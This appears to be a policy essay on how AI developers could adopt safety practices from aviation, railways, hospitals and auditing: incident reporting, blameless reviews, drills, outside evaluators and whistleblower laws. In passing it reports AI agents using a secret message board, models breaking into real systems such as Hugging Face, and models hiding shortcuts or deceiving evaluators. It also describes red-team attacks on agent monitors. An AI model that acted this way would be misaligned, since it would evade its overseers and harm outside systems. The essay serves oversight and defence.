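The *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA handles a report from, say, a pilot who flew at the wrong altitude. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and one may phone the pilot with questions. They remove anything that identifies the pilot and destroy the original. If the report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. In return, the FAA waives any fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, broke the rule by accident and has had no violation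 in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. By the program's own account, nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented. The number of reports doesn't measure safety either, since it rises both when pilots make more mistakes and when they become more willing to admit them.

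Railways provide better evidence. A similar American scheme sends anonymised reports to a team of workers, managers and government staff, who look for causes and recommend changes. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Continued Improvements at One C3RS Site* (2015) found that the rate of derailments caused by human factors, per car moved, fell by 41% at one site after the changes began. The rate did not change at a similar site on the same railway without the scheme. The result comes from only one site and can't separate the effect of the reports from that of the team's recommendations.

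Reporting can fail, as it has in hospitals. The inspector general of the US health department examined 266 cases of patient harm. Hospitals' reporting and monitoring systems had missed 49% of them, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm.

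An AI developer could have both problems. In May 2026, one team at OpenAI saw agents using a secret message board, but the people leading the response in July didn't know about it. This resembles the gap before the TWA crash, but within a single company. Staff can only report a near miss if they recognise one, which is hard when odd behaviour is common.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for easy reporting channels and a routine for turning reports into new tests and guidance. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) thinks voluntary sharing generally works better than formal incident reports for near misses. But confidentiality would be harder to protect than in aviation, because removing a name does little to protect someone when only a few people could have made the mistake. A neutral body could make sources harder to identify by pooling reports from several developers.

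At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the psychologist Cristina Banks warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can encourage them not to report any. If an AI company gave bonuses for incident-free training runs, staff might therefore report fewer incidents even if just as many occurred.

### Reviews that seek causes

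An error report is of little use unless somebody works out why the error happened. In a *blameless review*, staff reconstruct what each person knew at the time and ask why the error was easy to make and hard to notice. For example, if an engineer mistakenly exposes a model's reasoning to a grader, the review might find that any team can add a grader and no one checks what it reads. Staff can then introduce a check on every grader instead of reprimanding the engineer for carelessness.

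The railway teams worked in this way. One of their remedies was to hang bright tags in the driver's cab as reminders of special procedures, which helped every driver and not only the one who had forgotten. According to surveys taken before and after, the scheme also improved relations between workers and managers.

A blameless policy can still exclude deliberate violations, as the FAA's waiver does. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that AI developers adopt a similar "just culture", in which people can report problems without retaliation. A company still has to investigate possible sabotage, but a separate team should do it, because witnesses will say less in a blameless review if they think the reviewers are looking for a culprit.

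Reviews also take time that managers may prefer to spend elsewhere. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that the hospitals investigated few of the harmful events they captured and made improvements after even fewer. A review is therefore more likely to lead to improvements if it names a person responsible for the change, sets a deadline and includes a later check that the change has worked.

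### Two studies of the surgical checklist

Checklists guard against lapses of memory. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues tested a 19-item surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams paused three times to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the number of sponges. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

The result was hard to reproduce. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals before and after the hospitals adopted surgical checklists. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The data on deaths were compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a slight rise, so the checklists may have helped, but they are very unlikely to have halved deaths in hospitals like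 these.

The 2009 trial had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements may have contributed to its result. The participating hospitals also trained their teams and wanted the checklist to work, whereas Ontario required hospitals to report whether they used one. Some Ontario teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations.

AI developers who only add a form to the release process should probably expect results closer to Ontario's. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) complain in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people in computing often treat a checklist as a standard to pass, when it works best as a way to find and discuss risks. A useful checklist for a hacking test might have five questions, including whether the sandbox can reach the internet and who will answer an alert at night. The team would have to test the connection before answering, and could not start the hacking test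 until someone had done so.

### Letting anyone stop a run

On an American aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck who sees a danger can halt flight operations without asking an officer. An equivalent rule in AI development would let any rater, engineer or contractor pause a training run or a test. OpenAI's researchers wanted something similar after a training run with a reversed reward continued while they slept.

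Permission to stop work may not achieve much on its own. The nearest good evidence is probably a 2005 trial by Ken Hillman and colleagues in 23 Australian hospitals. In 12 of them, any member of staff could summon an emergency team to a patient who met certain danger signs. Staff there called emergency teams nearly three times as often as staff in the other 11, but the rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was not significantly lower. Staff still failed to call for many patients who met the criteria. The trial tested summoning help rather than stopping work, but both require a junior person to interrupt senior ones.

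At the National Academies workshop, Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed reasons why people stay silent about danger, including steep hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. A company can reduce that fear by thanking people for false alarms. Knowing what a false alarm costs also helps. Suppose a six-hour pause wastes $300,000 of computing time, and an unnoticed fault would cost $30 million in retraining. If the pause would reveal the fault, it is worth it whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 1%, so a policy of pausing can save money even if most pauses turn out to be unnecessary.

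*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the people who can halt a release should not answer to the managers under pressure to ship it. It also recommends requiring fresh evidence of safety at each stage of a release. That way, nobody would have to prove danger in order to stop one, which is what engineers had to do before Challenger's last launch.

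Large internet companies use a stopping rule agreed in advance. In *site reliability engineering*, a discipline developed at Google, a team sets an "error budget" for each service. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up its budget, the team delays new features. Kroll and colleagues point out that senior managers can often overrule the delay, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards.

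### Automatic checks on the configuration

Software is better than people at checking the same settings a thousand times. Medicine has long used it to catch slips such as writing 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. David Bates and colleagues (1998) found that serious medication errors fell by 55% at a Boston hospital after doctors began ordering drugs through a computer, which offered standard doses and checked for some dangerous combinations. But Ross Koppel and colleagues (2005) found 22 ways a similar system at another hospital could help cause errors, for example by making it easy to select the wrong patient.

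For AI, the most useful checks would test what the system does as well as what its settings file contains. Here is how engineers could check for three of the errors that have already happened:

| Error | Automatic check |
|---|---|
| Reversed reward | Score one good and one terrible answer before training, and refuse to start if the terrible one wins |
| Grader can read the reasoning | Put a random marker in the reasoning, and stop the run if it reaches the grader |
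| Filter switched off | Send each platform a harmless test request that the filter should block, every day, and raise an alarm if it gets through |

Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its contractors' platforms for 11 months. A daily test would probably have revealed this within a day. OpenAI's scan for exposed reasoning shows that developers can build such checks, although OpenAI first used it on runs that had already finished.

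These checks catch only the errors their designers anticipated. An engineer can also break a check by accident, and a broken check looks the same as a working one that has found no errors. Engineers can test whether a check still works by deliberately introducing a fault it should catch.

### Planting faults to see how many are caught

In a planted-fault drill, a small team secretly inserts errors into training code, test settings or data, then counts how many the usual reviewers and software find. If they find 12 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Finding 60 out of 100 would narrow it to about 50% to 70%.

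Reviewers can also use a drill to estimate how many real faults they missed. Suppose they found 30 real faults during the same period. If they catch 60% of real faults too, there were about 50 in total, and they missed about 20. The estimate of missed faults ranges from about 7 to about 53 across the interval for that rate.

All of this assumes that planted faults resemble real ones. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted faults but only 20% of the real ones, the 30 real faults they found came from about 150, and they missed about 120 rather than the estimated 20. People tend to plant errors they can think of, and reviewers think of the same ones. The best sources are therefore past mistakes and near misses, altered enough that nobody recognises them. The calculation also assumes that reviewers don't know a drill is on, since they may look harder than usual if they do.

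Drills can expose weaknesses that ordinary records don't show. In results leaked in 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a similar drill, and its testers caught only 13.6%. Internet companies go further and deliberately break parts of their live services to see whether the rest recovers, a practice called *chaos engineering*.

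A planted fault can do damage if it spreads beyond the drill. In November 1979, a training scenario made live screens at North American air defence headquarters show a large Soviet missile attack, and officers had to check their radars and satellites to establish that the attack was not real. An AI developer should run drills on small copies of its training system where possible, and keep a list of every planted fault so that it can remove them all.

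### Are accidents unavoidable?

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations in the 1980s called them *high-reliability organisations*. Their staff treat small anomalies as warnings, rehearse for emergencies and let whoever knows most about a problem take charge of it, whatever their rank. Reporting, blameless reviews and stop authority are part of this approach.

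In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both *complex interaction*, where parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see, and *tight coupling*, where trouble spreads too quickly for anyone to step in. No list of likely accidents would have included the maintenance tag at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979. *Organizational Risks* describes how the tag hid lights that would have shown a closed valve.

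Perrow also thought that extra safety devices could make a system less safe, since each one adds parts that can interact. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected the record to support the optimists, but found a long series of near misses that fitted Perrow's theory better.

Both theories are hard to refute. Researchers picked the high-reliability organisations because of their good records, and some of those records may have been due to luck. A follower of Perrow can explain any long run without an accident by saying that the system was not complex enough or that its accident is still to come.

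AI development has complex interactions almost everywhere, because nobody fully understands how a model's training produces its behaviour. GPT-4o's flattery came from several changes that each looked beneficial alone. But the coupling varies a great deal:

| Activity | How much time people have to step in |
|---|---|
| Training a model | Usually hours or days, and engineers can return to a saved version |
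| Releasing a chatbot | Some, since OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, though millions had already used the new one |
| Running many agents with tools | Often very little, because agents act faster than people can read |
| Losing control of the weights | None, because nobody can recall every copy |

The high-reliability practices are most promising in training and before release, when a developer has time to wait. Perrow's warning applies more to fleets of agents and to stolen weights. For these, removing the danger, for instance by giving agents no password to a shared system, is safer than adding another monitor. Kroll and colleagues take a similar view, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. She argues that added controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system, but that redesigning the system to remove the hazard is even better.

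### Safety culture at AI companies

These practices work only if people use them even when it is inconvenient. Outsiders know little about whether people at AI companies do, and recent studies are mostly based on documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. On building a risk culture, eight scored 10% or less. Anthropic scored 50% for promising regular security training, and xAI scored the same for saying it might survey its employees about future developments in AI. Anthropic and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, made arguably the strongest commitments to let staff speak up.

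A company's documents may not show which of these practices it follows, because it could leave out every practice it uses or describe ones it never carries out. The same problem limits the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index found that the leading companies' fuller safety frameworks still sometimes fail to make clear who has the authority to decide.

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers face the same pressures that led to the Challenger disaster and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They had no inside data, and they accept that the signs they cite, such as safety researchers resigning, also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest using changes in safety policy to distinguish companies that are learning from those whose standards are slipping. The changes should follow new safety findings if a company is learning,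 but follow rivals' launches and loosen the rules if its standards are slipping. OpenAI's decision in 2025 to allow itself weaker requirements when a rival takes risks looks like slipping standards, but one revision isn't enough to establish a pattern.

The railway study is a model for better evidence. It surveyed hundreds of workers and managers three times over five years and compared their answers with derailments. No leading AI developer seems to have published anything similar. A survey alone would be weak evidence, since staff who own shares may flatter their employer, but a company could check the answers against its drill results and the time it takes to fix reported faults.

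### Does AI change too quickly for this?

Sponge counts work in surgery because they target a familiar error, as surgeons have left sponges in patients for more than a century. An AI developer may replace its training method within months, and its next serious failure may be of a kind that nobody has seen. Barkett and colleagues admit that their comparison with older industries is imperfect, because it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning. Learning can also be slow, since the railway's results came from almost five years of data after the first changes.

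The objection is strongest against checklists and automatic checks, which list known failures and go out of date as the technology changes. Giving each item an expiry date would help, as would choosing questions that outlast any one method. For example, whether a grader can read the reasoning and whether a sandbox is really closed will matter for as long as developers use graders and sandboxes.

Reporting, reviews and the authority to stop work don't require anyone to know in advance what will go wrong, and they are more valuable when failures are new. For example, pilots now use the Aviation Safety Reporting System to report problems with drones and satellite navigation that its founders could not have foreseen.

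Kroll and colleagues answer the objection with site reliability engineering, which keeps large internet services running although their software changes constantly. This shows that such practices can survive rapid change, but websites are an easier case than AI. When a website fails, customers complain within minutes and the company loses money, so its managers have good reason to respect the error budget. Customers may be happy for months with a model that has learned to hide its shortcuts, and the company may have no commercial reason to look for the fault.

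## Do outside evaluators, audits and whistleblower laws help?

Outside evaluators and employees who go to the authorities can expose faults that a company's managers have no commercial reason to look for. But AI developers still decide what most outsiders may see, and auditors in other industries have hidden violations when the companies they checked chose and paid them.

### What an outsider adds

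Staff who own shares gain from an early release, while outsiders are mostly exposed to the harm if it goes wrong. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside scientists would therefore strike a different balance between speed and safety. Outsiders also provide another way for bad news to get out. A manager can ignore an engineer's memo more easily than a published report or a letter from a state attorney general.

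Sometimes an outsider can help just by asking for records, which is how Anthropic discovered the earliest of its four hacking incidents. METR's *Updates* provide more direct evidence, describing two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders attacked the systems that monitor a developer's own agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems, and later a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises revealed several new weaknesses.

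Evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. They also cannot show whether a company's monitors cover all of its internal use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR assessed each company as a whole, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

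### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment in Anthropic's offices.

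Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

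OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays before publication, and each evaluator has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in narrow categories |
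| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run at first |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone could tell | Can't freely publish what staff say |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and reward hacking | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
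| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team can use what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

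Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December for a pilot assessment inside OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

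Sam Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators but argues that they fall short of that pledge. Transluce, one of the evaluators, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it expects broader access for a second assessment in early 2027.

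### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Redactions can limit how much of an outside evaluator's evidence is published, as they did in METR's November assessment of how far AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

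For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a much wider right than the one it announced in October. METR had started in August, which may explain the difference. METR could still say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers can still see METR's analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores, which puts recent progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other choices of method give results from 1.1, which is hardly any change, to 2.9, which is far above the factor of two in Anthropic's safety policy. METR settled on about two, and readers have to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see.

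Redactions don't always hide much. METR (2026) checked five redactions in an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk and concluded that revealing them would have done the company some harm without much improving the public's understanding. Anthropic's reason in November is also plausible, since rivals would want to know exactly how a competitor speeds up research. But that reason applies to almost any detailed evidence of acceleration, so the public may be able to check less as the acceleration becomes more dangerous.

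Cotra points out that secrecy also lets companies favour friendly evaluators, because nobody can tell a friendly investigation from a thorough one when evaluators publish only a verdict. Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" developers' safety claims, because most of them are too vague to prove or disprove. On this view, evaluators should mainly investigate open questions and publish what they find.

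### When the company chooses its auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to commission a yearly pollution audit. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things:

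- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when about 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved. The researchers introduced most of the rule changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

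Auditors may be more lenient with companies they know, as well as with those that pay them. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers to global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit and when they had visited the factory before. The study was observational, and some factories may simply have improved between visits. Still, the finding is a reason to rotate evaluators who work inside an AI company for years.

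METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by accepting no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, although AI companies do give it a significant amount of free computing. Other funders committed about $71 million to it in six months.

But METR still needs the companies' permission to see anything. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access and METR has too few staff. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

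Despite those ties, METR criticised Anthropic in its review of the August risk report. The threat to access is a more serious concern. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute is a government body that doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it could not require Anthropic to give it access to the model.

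Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank can't lawfully send its examiners away, but a review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis found its examiners too deferential to the banks they supervised. Evaluators with no legal powers could find it even harder to challenge the companies they evaluate.

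Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet its chosen evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm that had already agreed to help sell Claude to businesses. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and admits there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI, which suggests Goodfire values its independence.

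No AI developer seems to have adopted the Gujarat model, in which someone other than the developer assigns the evaluators, pays them and rechecks a sample of their work. Developers could contribute to a common fund without choosing who receives the money. They would probably object to giving outsiders access to their most secret work, but a regulator could let them reject an evaluator for security reasons, though not for harsh past findings.

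### What developers must report

Three sets of rules require developers to report serious incidents:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
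| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

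The American fines are small for the companies they cover. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation in California.

SB 53 also defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. It covers catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception. Models from four developers broke into real systems in 2026, but nobody is known to have been hurt, so the law may not have required reports about most of those cases.

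SB 53 and the RAISE Act hold large developers to the safety plans they publish but, as Delaney and colleagues note, set no minimum standard for those plans. A developer can therefore comply more easily by promising less. The European code of practice is more specific, for example in requiring protection against insiders, but it binds only the companies that signed it. Other companies have to show by different means that they comply with the AI Act.

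Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can catch a company that ignores its own plan, but it will do less about a weak plan. The Gujarat results are also a warning against letting developers choose and pay auditors whose work no one rechecks.

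### OpenAI's exit agreements

Incident-reporting laws work only if the company admits that an incident happened. If it doesn't, outsiders may depend on an employee to tell them, and in 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made speaking out risky even for former employees.

That May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement secret. Those who refused could lose *vested equity*, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

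Altman apologised, saying he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. OpenAI removed the provision and released former employees from their promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism and to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts.

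### Who may speak, and to whom

SB 53 partly addresses the concerns in that letter. It protects an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee may go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month and brief directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

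But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who rates answers, or a product engineer who notices that a filter is off, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which is mainly about illegal conduct.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own. New York's general labour law protects employees, former employees and contractors who tell a supervisor or a public body about illegal activity or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois's general law also covers employees who report such dangers.

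The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, who may report inside the company or directly to an authority. The European AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. People in San Francisco can use the channel, but European law may not prevent an American employer from dismissing them.

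A federal law could fill some of the gaps left by state laws. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who tell their employer, a regulator or Congress about AI security flaws, violations of federal law or a failure to deal with substantial dangers. Those who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

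### Whistleblowers and leakers

Staff monitoring can make a whistleblower look like a spy, and secrecy rules can treat the two alike. A confidentiality agreement that bars an engineer from selling a file to a rival may also bar a colleague from sending it to the attorney general. But if the law protected all copying by people who say they are worried about safety, thieves would make the same claim.

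In American law, whether a disclosure is protected depends mostly on who receives it. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. These limits keep training methods away from rivals, but if the authorities do nothing, SB 53 does not protect an employee who takes the concern elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the trade secrets law protects people who report dangers that break no law.

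Under the European directive, a person who has reported to an authority may go public if it takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. A person may also go public immediately if the public is in imminent danger. The second rule suits AI better because three months can be long enough to train and release a new model, though a frightened employee may misjudge whether a danger is imminent.

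Anyone who receives a developer's secrets must also protect them. METR, an outside evaluator, disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that works at several developers could become a more attractive target than any one of them, which is a reason to keep the most sensitive records on the developers' premises.

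### Have the laws been used?

The clearest public dispute over SB 53 came from a watchdog group, the Midas Project, rather than a whistleblower. In February 2026 the group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's safety plan required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the plan's wording was ambiguous. Because of the law, critics had a published commitment to hold the company to, but only the attorney general can seek a fine.

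Research suggests that employees can expose more corporate fraud than auditors or regulators do. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

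Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. SB 53 offers no such reward. A reward would be hard to calculate for a danger that has not yet caused any losses, and a large one might tempt people to exaggerate.

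From January 2027, California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the whistleblower and incident reports they receive. The summaries will provide the first official figures on how often people use the law.
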